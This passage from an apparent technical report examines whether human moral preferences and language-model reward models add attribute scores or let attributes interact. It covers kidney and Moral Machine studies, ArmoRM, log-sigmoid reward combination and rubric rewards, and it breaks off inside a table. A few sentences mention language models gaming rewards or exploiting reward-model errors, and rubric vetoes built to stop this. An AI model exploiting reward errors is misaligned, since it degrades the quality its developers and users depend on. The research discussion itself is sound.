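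In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) gave each whole patient profile a score instead of giving each attribute a weight. These scores can represent any interaction between attributes, because a profile's score need not equal the sum of separate contributions from its attributes. However, the method can require many scores. Three attributes with two levels each make eight profiles, but the two kidney datasets discussed below have 81 and 405. The method also can't make predictions for a profile that nobody has compared with another.

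### The philosophical case against adding

Philosophers questioned additivity in ethics long before these datasets existed. In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan criticized a common way of testing whether a factor matters morally. A philosopher describes two cases that differ only in that factor, such as whether someone kills a person or lets that person die. The philosopher then concludes that the factor matters in general if one case seems worse, or that it never matters in itself if the cases seem equally bad.

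Kagan objected that these conclusions follow only if each factor contributes separately and the contributions add up. For example, killing an attacker in self-defence may be no worse than letting the attacker die, even if killing an innocent person is much worse than letting one die. The moral difference between killing and letting die would then depend on another factor, so no single pair of cases could show how much that difference matters in general.

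The objection also applies to preference data. A comparison between two patients who differ only in life years gained measures the effect of life years for that kind of patient. To extend the result to other kinds of patients, a developer must assume additivity or repeat the comparison with those patients. But Kagan's argument is about what moral theories may assume, and whether people's own judgments contain interactions is an empirical question.

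### What people say about their reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the US public between January and July 2024. They asked each participant to imagine serving on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which patient attributes should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices. The patient descriptions covered years of life gained, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

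The first comparison was tailored to each participant. The two patients differed in two attributes that the participant had called relevant, and each attribute favoured a different patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone. The researchers chose them because many people in an earlier study had changed their answers when shown them again. The interviewees disagreed on both, with 14 of 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 of 20 in the other.

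Half the participants applied thresholds or other nonlinear transformations to attributes. Keswani and colleagues count thresholds as evidence against additivity, but an additive utility can represent a threshold on a single attribute.

Other remarks do describe interactions. Two participants said that child dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young, because a young patient probably has young children. Some of the artificial decision makers in the 2024 active-learning simulations were built with this kind of interaction.

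A third participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in one comparison than in another because the patients were more alike in other respects. This remark is harder to interpret. If the weight really depended on how similar the two patients were, no utility function could represent it, since a utility function scores each patient separately. But an additive utility function with fixed weights could lead to the same choices. When two patients have similar numbers of dependents and similar life expectancy, waiting time determines the choice even if its weight has not changed, and a person might well describe that as giving it more weight.

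The participants also rated how well five descriptions of a decision strategy matched their own. Although some participants described interactions, many chose the strategy that resembles a linear model, in which the decision maker assigns weights to attributes and adds up the weighted values. They could say which weights were larger but could not give numbers. The interviews were not designed to measure how common interactions are, and people's descriptions of their reasoning may not match how they choose.

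### Rules that depend on context

Cousins and colleagues turned these interviews into a model that they could fit to choices. In its first stage, the decision maker applies an editing rule to each attribute. The rule may ignore the attribute, cut it off at a threshold, let its value level off or leave it as it is. In the second stage, the decision maker combines the edited values and compares the patients. With a logistic link, the model is

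log-odds of choosing A over B = Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ; context of A) − hᵢ(bᵢ; context of B)]

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for attribute i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the patients' levels of that attribute. The context is one or more chosen attributes whose values can change the editing rules for the others. If the context is empty, the utility is additive.

The noninteractive compositionality axiom leads to the version with an empty context. Its relaxed form, conditionally interactive compositionality, applies only to changes outside the context. If two of a patient's attributes outside the context are changed, the probability of choosing the patient with both changes over the original must follow from the probabilities of choosing a patient with each single change over the original.

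The factoring theorem derives the formula from this axiom and three others: the order of presentation has no effect; the result of A against C follows from A against B and B against C; and for any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option that it beats with exactly that probability. The argument has three steps:

1. The three other axioms imply that there is a link function under which comparisons add up. With a logistic link, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C equal the log-odds of A over C. Each option therefore has a single utility.
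2. One patient can be turned into another by changing one attribute at a time. By the first step, the total difference in utility is the sum of the differences along the way.
3. Within a fixed context, the compositionality axiom prevents the other attributes from altering the size of each difference. Each attribute outside the context therefore has its own function, which may vary with the context.

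The third general axiom is an idealization, since a study with 81 possible patients cannot supply every probability. The resulting model is like a decision tree that branches on the context and has an additive model at the end of each branch. In the running example, correctness would be the context, and detail would add 1 to utility on the branch for correct replies and subtract 1 on the branch for wrong ones. If the context contains only correctness, the model cannot represent an interaction between detail and tone.

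### Accuracy on kidney choices

Cousins and colleagues fitted the model to choices from Boerstler and colleagues' study of whether moral judgments are stable. In Study One, 15 people compared patients who differed in child dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and serious crimes, with three levels of each. In Study Two, 40 people compared patients on elderly dependents, life years gained, waiting time, working hours and obesity. Participants answered 60 questions a day on ten days. Cousins and colleagues removed repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks, which left an average of about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two.

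They fitted a separate model to each person and allowed one context attribute, which they selected using held-out answers. For Study One, this model has 20 free values per person. A linear model has 4, an additive model with an arbitrary curve for each attribute has 8, and a separate score for each profile would require 80. A penalty discouraged the editing rules from differing between contexts, so the model paid a price for each interaction. The average accuracy on new choices was as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

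| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Additive model with curved terms | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |

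On real people's choices, the two-stage model's accuracy was at most 0.01 higher than logistic regression's, well within the reported spread. It was clearly more accurate than the additive model with curved terms, but this does not show that interactions helped. The additive model also did worse than logistic regression, even though its curved terms can also fit straight lines, so it probably overfitted. A cleaner test would compare the two-stage model with and without a context attribute, but for the real participants the researchers chose only among versions with one.

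The larger gain on simulated people does not come from interactions, because there the researchers did leave the context empty. The five simulated decision makers followed rules from the interviews. One gave a patient one point for having any dependents, one for having waited more than six years and one for gaining more life years than the other patient, then added random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. Thresholds like these favour a model with curved terms. The ordinary additive model also did better than logistic regression on these data.

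The best evidence for an interaction comes from one participant in Study One. In the two-stage model fitted to this person's choices, decades of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The first dependent counted for much more than the second, and past crimes hardly counted. A decision tree fitted to the same choices also found that life years mattered only without dependents, so the pattern does not come only from the two-stage model's form. But the two-stage model was again only slightly more accurate than logistic regression, at 0.78 against 0.76, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.04.

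Matched questions, for which any additive utility predicts the same choice frequencies, would test this person's preferences more directly. If two patients differ only in how many decades they would gain and neither has dependents, we would expect this person to usually choose the one who would gain more. If both have a dependent, we would expect the choice to be close to even.

### Curved terms and products in four datasets

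*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine many people's preferences into one objective. Its main analysis assumes that each person's utility is linear in a fixed list of terms. The list can include squares and products of attributes, but the paper uses the raw attributes wherever a dataset supplies them. An appendix tests whether richer utilities would change the results.

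They first added a square of each attribute. This allows returns to diminish or increase, but the utility remains additive. Besides kidney and Moral Machine choices, they used choices by people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a programme that distributes donated food, and choices between language-model replies from a dataset called Community Alignment. They fitted a model to each person and tested it on answers held out from the fit:

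| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares | Log loss, linear | Log loss, with squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 0.285 | 0.263 |
| Food rescue | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.447 | 0.542 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.005 | 2.024 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 0.512 | 0.544 |

Log loss is the average that Bradley-Terry fitting minimizes, calculated here on the held-out answers, so lower is better. The squares improved both accuracy and log loss only on kidney choices, where they helped for 56 of 77 people. On food rescue, they helped for 3 of 19. On Community Alignment, they raised accuracy but worsened log loss, perhaps because that dataset's attributes already come from a nonlinear model of the text.

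About 23% of the kidney questions repeated one that the person had already answered. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that people chose differently on 6.9% of these repeats, and conclude that no model could predict more than 93.1% of answers correctly. The linear model reached 89.9% and the curved one 92.5%, which would leave little for interactions to explain. But that ceiling may be too low. If 6.9% is the rate at which two answers to the same question disagree, a model that predicts the same answer both times still gets one of the two right, and the ceiling is about 96.5%. Interactions could then matter for several percent of the answers.

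The researchers tested interactions directly only on the Moral Machine. They added the products of all 190 pairs of the twenty character types. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 58.1%, and log loss rose from 1.005 to 1.976. They conclude that even structure the curved model cannot represent did not improve prediction.

This result would be expected whether or not people's preferences contain interactions. Each person made 69 comparisons, and a fifth were held out at a time, so each fit had about 55 comparisons from which to estimate weights for 190 products as well as the original weights. Even the linear model had too little data. Its log loss was 1.005, which is worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving every option a 50% chance. The researchers also kept the strength of the penalty on large coefficients fixed. A separate, stronger penalty on the products would have brought the interacting model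 closer to the linear one and limited how much worse it performed.

The kidney data would have suited the test much better. Five attributes form only ten pairs, and each person answered several hundred questions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured what a developer would lose by treating utilities as linear. They measured welfare by how much better off people are than if the system chose at random between two options. The regret is the share of this welfare lost if the system follows the average linear utility when people's utilities are really the curved ones:

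| Dataset | Welfare regret |
|---|---|
| Food rescue | 0.9% |
| Kidney allocation | 1.1% |
| Moral Machine | 1.7% |
| Community Alignment | 4.0% |

These losses are small because the two utilities rarely disagree about which option is better, and when they do, the options tend to be close in value. But both utilities are additive, so the figures do not measure the loss from leaving out interactions, which can be larger. In the table of correct and wrong replies, the best additive model gives detail a weight of zero, so it can only choose at random in two of the six possible comparisons. If all six are equally common, its regret on the same measure is 20%. The utilities in that table are invented, and nobody has calculated the corresponding figure for the four datasets.

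### Finding principles in fifteen million decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, pooled 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save, instead of fitting a separate model to each person. Their starting model, which has 22 parameters, adds up a value for each character in a group, then subtracts a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally.

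The researchers wanted to find out which further terms belonged in the model, but simply trying all of them was impractical. A straightforward coding of the dilemmas gives more than 11,000 three-way interactions, and with so much data even a trivial improvement in fit counts as statistically significant. Looking for the dilemmas with the largest errors does not work well either. If f is the true pattern of choices, g the simple model and y the observed data, then

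average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + noise variance

The largest errors often reflect noise. In the dilemma with the largest error, over 99% of 649 people appeared to sacrifice four humans to save a dog and three cats. Between 11% and 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas, which suggests that the first result is a fault in the data.

Scientific regret minimization replaces y with the predictions of a neural network trained on the same decisions. If the network's errors are small enough relative to the noise, comparing the simple model's predictions with the network's is a better guide to what the simple model lacks than comparing them with y. The researchers looked for a pattern in the largest gaps between the two models' predictions, added a term for it to the simple model, refitted that model and repeated the process. They judged the dataset large enough for this method because the network,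 with over three thousand parameters, predicted new decisions better than the simple model.

The first gaps concerned humans and animals. Often a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the human's higher value in the simple model. In one such dilemma the model predicted that 70% of people would sacrifice the human, when only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals, along with five others, such as one that favours the young over the old. Later rounds added finer distinctions and then combinations:

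| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Character values only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| With six principles | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With finer principles | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen decision to save one side above a randomly chosen decision not to save it. The new terms raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in total. The test set contained about three million decisions, so sampling error is about 0.02 points if the decisions are independent.

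Interactions, as defined here, are between attributes of the same option, so not all of these terms qualify. The principle about humans and animals depends on both options, because it applies only if one side has humans and the other has animals. A similar term that depends on one side alone could give a bonus to any group with at least one human. The bonus would cancel when both groups include a human, and otherwise favour humans over animals. This term would be an interaction, since the first human in a group would add the bonus and the second would not. The two-way and three-way combinations, such as illegal crossing by humans in front of the car, are closer to ordinary product terms, but they combine principles that themselves depend on both sides.

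### Three experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only one of the three provides strong evidence of an interaction.

That experiment was about children who cross illegally. Participants chose between a child and an old adult, or between the same two with another adult added to each side. In an additive model, the added adults cancel out, so the same proportion of people should save the child's side in both versions. The researchers predicted that the proportions would differ when the child's side was crossing illegally, because people excuse children for breaking the rules but not the adults with them. The difference was significant in three of the four comparisons with illegal crossing, and in one of the eight with legal crossing or no signal.

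These are matched questions too, so neither a wrong link function nor disagreement between people with additive utilities can explain the result. Larger groups might make people choose less consistently, which could shift the frequencies without any interaction, but then the frequencies should also have shifted when the child's side was crossing legally. Most plausibly, the penalty for crossing illegally depends on who is in the group.

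In another experiment, people chose whether to save a human or a dog. They saved a criminal 11% to 28% less often than a homeless man, an old man or an adult man, and all eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization, because their model had to drop its principle of favouring humans over animals when the human was a criminal. The experiment alone does not require that interpretation, because an additive model that gives criminals a lower value also predicts that people will save them less often.

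The remaining experiment tested how missing crossing signals affected choices between a man and a woman or between an athlete and a large person. When the car was heading towards the person participants tended to value more, they treated a missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading towards the other person, they saved that person less often than the halfway point would imply. All four predicted differences were significant, and the four comparisons where the researchers expected no difference showed none.

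However, the researchers calculated the halfway point from percentages, so the result depends on the link function. Suppose people save someone 50% of the time if the person is crossing legally and 5% of the time if not. The average is 27.5%, but with a logistic link, a utility exactly halfway between the two gives only about 19%. Someone people seldom save can therefore fall below the average of the percentages even if the utility is additive. This may account for some of the asymmetry, though the pattern for the more valued person would need its own explanation.

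### What sample size explains

Added terms made predictions worse in one Moral Machine analysis and better in the other. Much of this difference comes from the amount of data. When Agrawal and colleagues trained their models on subsets of different sizes, the simple models predicted well from little data, while the neural network predicted poorly. The simple models hardly improved with more data, and the network overtook them.

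Another comparison shows how much small samples reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues' model with only character values predicted 71.9% of decisions, although it used the same values for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues' linear models used the same twenty character types with separate weights for each person, but predicted only 60.1%. The two studies selected different dilemmas and participants, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is about ten times the improvement that Agrawal and colleagues got from all their additional principles. For someone with 69 recorded choices, better estimates of the basic weights would probably improve predictions far more than interaction terms would.

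The two studies also tested different terms, so sample size alone does not explain their different results. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested products of pairs of character types. Their attributes did not include the crossing signal or whether the car had to swerve, so no amount of data could have shown that people judge illegal crossing differently when children do it. The products could represent some of the other patterns, such as a second human adding less than the first, but not those that depend on the group on the other side.

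Agrawal and colleagues' model describes the pooled choices of a population. As shown earlier, people with different additive utilities can together produce an apparent interaction, so some of the 1.2-point improvement could come from disagreement between people. The experiment with children is less open to this objection because of its matched design, but it does not show how many participants made the distinction or how strongly.

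A term that improves accuracy only slightly on average can also prevent large errors in particular cases. The principle about humans and animals helped raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, but without it the model predicted the wrong majority in some dilemmas. Leaving it out would matter much more if an AI system faced mostly dilemmas of that kind.

A hierarchical model with interaction terms could estimate each interaction mainly from the population and adjust it for a person only as far as that person's own choices justified. For a simpler test of individuals, one could use the kidney data to fit an additive model with curved terms to each person's choices, add the ten pairwise products with a separate penalty, and compare the two models' predictions on new choices. With several hundred answers per person, this test could detect a strong interaction, such as life years counting only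 for patients without dependents.

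## Combining attributes in the reward models of language models

The models of moral choice described each option by a handful of attributes, but a language model's reply does not come with a list of attributes. Most reward models are therefore neural networks that take the text of the prompt and the reply as input and output one score. Other reward models first score several attributes of the reply separately, and the developer must then choose a rule for combining the scores.

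### One score for the whole reply

To build a reward model of the first kind, a developer usually takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The network scores the preferred and the rejected reply to the same prompt, and training adjusts it to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to change the language model. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, one step works as follows:

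1. The language model writes several replies to a prompt, for example eight.
2. The reward model scores each reply.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the language model to make replies with positive results more probable and replies with negative results less probable, often with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

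Suppose a group contains one reply of each kind from the running example. If the rewards are the person's true utilities, the third step gives 1.34 to the correct, detailed reply, 0.45 to the correct, short one, −0.45 to the wrong, short one and −1.34 to the wrong, detailed one. If the rewards come from the best additive model, both correct replies get 1 and both wrong ones get −1. The language model then learns to be correct but doesn't learn when to go into detail.

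A neural reward model can avoid this loss. Its last layer is also a weighted sum, but of thousands of internal features that the network computes from the whole text. One of these features might respond to detail only in correct replies, even if the developer never specified that interaction.

However, training does not reveal which interactions the network has learned. The loss depends only on how well the scores predict the choices, and a network that favours long replies may predict most of them. Accuracy on new pairs reveals little about the interactions if correctness and detail usually occur together there too. For this reason, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call ordinary reward models black boxes in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They want to be able to say, for example, that a high score is due 40% to helpfulness and 60%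 to length. Such percentages assume that the contributions add up. When attributes interact, as correctness and detail do in the running example, the percentages depend on a convention for dividing the score between them.

A developer can still test for a particular interaction by writing four versions of a reply, as in the table of correct and wrong replies, scoring each with the reward model, and computing the difference of differences. The result describes the reward model, which may have learned an interaction that is absent from people's preferences.

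### Adding measured features to the text

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four measured features of each reply in addition to its text: length, toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and similarity in meaning to the prompt. Their score is

r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h × f)

where h is the network's internal summary of the text, f contains the four features, and h × f stands for products of the two. The last term allows the value of length, for instance, to depend on what the reply contains. Training fits all the weights to choices.

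The data were HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. Across ten language models, the features raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.10. The best model improved as follows:

| Input | AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
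| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Individually, the features hardly distinguish preferred from rejected replies. Preferred replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72% to 73% of each count as refusals. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the features matter through their interactions. A weak overall effect is compatible with this, since detail in the running example matters in every reply but has no effect on average. But an additive model could also produce the pattern in the table, because several weak signals together usually predict better than any one of them. The separate gains in AUC sum to 0.16, while the joint gain is 0.10, so the features' contributions to prediction partly overlap. To test for interactions, the full model would need to be compared with one that has all four features but no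 product term, and the paper does not report this comparison.

An analysis of one pair of replies suggests that the network has learned interactions between words. The word "alcohol" raises the score of the preferred reply, which advises breathing exercises instead of drinking, by 0.72. It raises the score of the rejected reply, which asks how the user feels without alcohol, by 0.14. Both replies contain the word twice, so the difference must come from the surrounding text.

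### Weighted sums of separate scores

Developers who want control over the balance between several goals usually train one reward model per goal and add up the scores:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, call this a "widely used paradigm". Their method trains a small collection of language models such that, for any weights a user might choose, at least one model is close to the best attainable. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model that reads the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, their method concentrates on the weights that the model currently serves worst.

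The weighted sum fixes the trade-off between goals. Under the standard objective, raising a reply's helpfulness score by 1 multiplies its probability relative to other replies by e^(w/β), where w is the weight of helpfulness and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With w = β = 0.5, the factor is 2.7, and it is the same for safe and dangerous replies. Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible set of weights, but not a user who values helpfulness only in safe replies. The weights are also hard to interpret. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but the trained model may not behave as they intended.

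Each score usually comes from a neural network, so a single score can reflect interactions between attributes. For example, a helpfulness score can be high for detailed correct replies and low for detailed wrong ones. If the developer scores correctness and detail separately and adds the two scores, this interaction is lost. Whether a weighted sum leaves out an important interaction therefore depends on how the developer divides quality into attributes.

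Thresholds are an alternative to weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximizes one goal while keeping the others above adjustable minimum levels. But if the thresholds apply to averages over many replies, as in the usual definition of a constrained problem, safer replies can still compensate for an unsafe one.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. This is an interaction between prompt and reply, like the earlier one between task and conciseness. ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built in 2024, represents this kind of interaction. They constructed it in two stages from an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B, an open language model:

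1. A linear regression on the network's internal features predicts 19 attribute scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The regression learns from ratings of individual replies in eight datasets.
2. A small gating network reads only the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. It learns from people's and AI systems' choices between replies in ten datasets, through the Bradley-Terry loss.

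Between the two stages, they correct for verbosity, because most of the scores rise with it. They subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the remaining correlation with verbosity is zero in a reference dataset. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ gₖ(x) × [rₖ(x, y) − λₖ × verbosity(x, y)]

where gₖ(x) is the weight of attribute k for prompt x, and λₖ is the size of the correction.

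Suppose the gate gives safety a weight of 0.7 for the question about explosives and 0.1 for the one about algebra. One more point of safety then adds 0.7 or 0.1 to the reward, so prompt and safety interact. For either prompt, however, the point adds the same amount whether the reply is helpful or unhelpful. Similarly, each point of verbosity lowers the reward by Σ gₖ(x)λₖ, which varies with the prompt but is the same for correct and wrong replies. The gate cannot make this penalty depend on correctness, because it does not take the reply as input. ArmoRM can therefore represent the preference for detail in correct but not wrong replies only if one of its 19 scores already contains that interaction.

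ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of replies, while the Bradley-Terry model whose network it uses scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1). This comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, which sets the weights based on the prompt, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and choices. Testing a version with the same 19 scores but fixed weights would have isolated it.

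Because ArmoRM's weights vary from prompt to prompt, the value it gives to a feature of the text varies too. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing the internals of reward models, warns that any single "reward direction" would be misleading for this model. The library can instead analyse the 19 scores separately.

Later methods obtain the weights in other ways. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a network to predict them from the prompt, using the scores of preferred replies as targets. If a preferred reply has scores r₁ to rₙ, the target for attribute k is

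e^(rₖ/τ) / Σ e^(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest score. The reasoning is that a preferred reply already strikes a good balance for its prompt. But the rejected reply does not enter the formula. Suppose both replies score 3 on harmlessness, while the preferred one scores 1 on helpfulness and the other 0. Only helpfulness can explain the choice, yet with τ = 1 the formula gives it a weight of 0.12 and harmlessness 0.88. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, update the weighting network and the language model in turns, and use the same formula on the model's own replies as a weaker guide.

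### Requiring every score to be good

With fixed weights, a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another, even for the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the goal that a reply should be good in every respect. They call a reply good on an attribute if people would prefer it to a reference reply on that attribute. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(rₖ − rₖʳᵉᶠ), where rₖʳᵉᶠ is the score of the reference reply. If judgements of the different attributes are independent, the probability that a reply is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The reward is the logarithm of that product:

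u(x, y) = Σ log σ(rₖ(x, y) − rₖʳᵉᶠ(x))

The logarithm suits the standard training objective because, when β = 1, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that it is good on every attribute.

Consider two replies with invented scores for helpfulness and safety, measured so that the reference reply scores 0 on both:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Minimum |
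|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1.36 | −1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.74 | 0.8 |

Reply A has a 95% chance of being good on helpfulness but only a 27% chance of being good on safety, so it has a 26% chance of being good on both. Reply B has a 69% chance of being good on each and a 48% chance of being good on both. If the language model initially produces the two replies equally often and β = 1, training on the sum makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, while training on the log-sigmoid form makes B 1.9 times as likely as A.

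A weighted sum would also put B ahead of A if safety had a greater weight, but it could not rank B first if there were a third reply, C, with a helpfulness of −1 and a safety of 3. A beats B when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.45, and C beats B when it is below 0.55, so at least one of them beats B whatever the weight. The log-sigmoid form ranks B first among the three.

This reward is still additive in the scores, as this report uses the term, so raising helpfulness from 0.8 to 3 adds 0.32 whatever the safety score. It favors balanced replies because each attribute has diminishing returns, as with the square roots in the earlier example. The minimum, by contrast, contains an interaction, since the same improvement adds nothing if safety is −1 and 2.2 if safety is 3. Taking the minimum also requires the two scores to share a scale. Subtracting a reference score aligns their zero points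 but not their units, which depend on how consistently people judged each attribute.

The independence assumption fills in information that the separate scores lack. If half of all judges would call a reply helpful and half would call it safe, the share who would call it both could be anything from 0 to 50%. Assuming independence sets it at 25%. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues acknowledge that the true answer may depend on interactions that the separate reward models cannot capture.

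They tested the method with Anthropic's comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and trained one small reward model on each set. They then used the combined rewards to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and, separately, to pick the best of up to 191 replies from the model before this training. The baseline was a weighted sum, for which they tried nine weights and kept the best. A reply counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in the training, scored it above the original model's median on both attributes.

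The log-sigmoid reward won more often than the weighted sum in both uses. Its replies also had more similar scores on the two attributes, while the weighted sum's replies were often much better on one than the other. When the trained model stayed close to the original, the advantage probably came from this balance. The advantage grew as the model moved further away, because the log-sigmoid function flattens at high scores, so the language model gains less reward by exploiting errors in the reward model.

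The test somewhat favours the method, since a win requires exactly what the log-sigmoid reward is designed to produce. It also compares linear functions with curved ones, rather than an additive function with one in which attributes interact. The choice of reference scores matters too. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid reward did worse than the untransformed reward when every prompt had the same reference score.

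### Points, vetoes and dependencies in rubrics

A rubric divides quality more finely, into a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks which criteria a reply meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the list and give each criterion a weight and a category, such as "Essential", "Important" or "Optional". Its instructions define an essential criterion as one that a response must meet to be valid. The usual weighted sum does not enforce this. If an essential criterion is worth five points and optional ones are worth one each, a reply can make up for missing the essential one by meeting five optional ones.

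A veto does implement it. *CARE* (2026) introduces criteria that guard against known ways of gaming the reward, and multiplies the ordinary score by the verdicts on them:

reward = ordinary score × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

Each s is 1 if the reply respects the constraint and 0 otherwise. An ordinary criterion worth 0.1 adds 0.1 to a reply that passes every constraint and nothing to one that fails any. With a single constraint, all the Möbius mass lies on pairs of the constraint and an ordinary criterion. With two constraints, it lies on triples, so a model limited to pairwise interactions could not represent the reward exactly.

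*CARE* cites earlier rubric methods in which similar vetoes were effective. However, if all eight replies in a group violate a constraint, they all get a reward of zero and GRPO can't learn from the group, even if some replies came much closer to passing than others. Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more harmful, because one wrongly reported violation reduces a good reply's reward to zero.

A reward model can account for dependencies between criteria without using a veto. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt. For example, credit for explaining a dose should depend on having named the right drug. The method adjusts the judge's score for each criterion based on the related criteria, then takes a weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The adjustment makes the reward non-additive in the original scores.

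Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the verdicts as evidence about an underlying quality, much as an exam treats answers as evidence of ability. In the standard two-parameter model, a reply of quality θ meets criterion i with probability

σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

where bᵢ is the criterion's difficulty and aᵢ measures how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones. A separate network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. This approach replaces the assigned points, but it does not introduce interactions between criteria. In this model, the verdicts affect the estimate of θ only through Σ aᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. That is another weighted sum, with weights that reflect how informative each criterion is.

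### Weighted sums against grouped criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares ways of combining criteria while keeping the prompts and the training algorithm the same. Its method, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. For a medical question, these might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if the reply meets all of its criteria:

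reward = Σ Wₖ × (product of the verdicts in group k) / Σ Wₖ

where Wₖ is the total weight of group k. The groups still add up, so a reply can compensate for a failed group with another group, but not for a failed criterion within its own group.

Rewarding a group of criteria only when all of them are met changes which criteria are worth improving. Suppose a group has 0.3 of the total weight and contains three equally important criteria. The language model meets the two easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. In a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting any one of them by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If all three must be met and the verdicts are independent, the same improvement adds about 0.005 for an easy criterion and 0.024 for the hard one.

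ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description, on which the judge gives one verdict. It adds a failure clause naming something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes a reply fail the group regardless of what else it contains.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions and measured two outcomes. Coverage is the score on criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that played no part in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. A language model judged both:

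| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None on rubrics | 26.6 | 54.1 |
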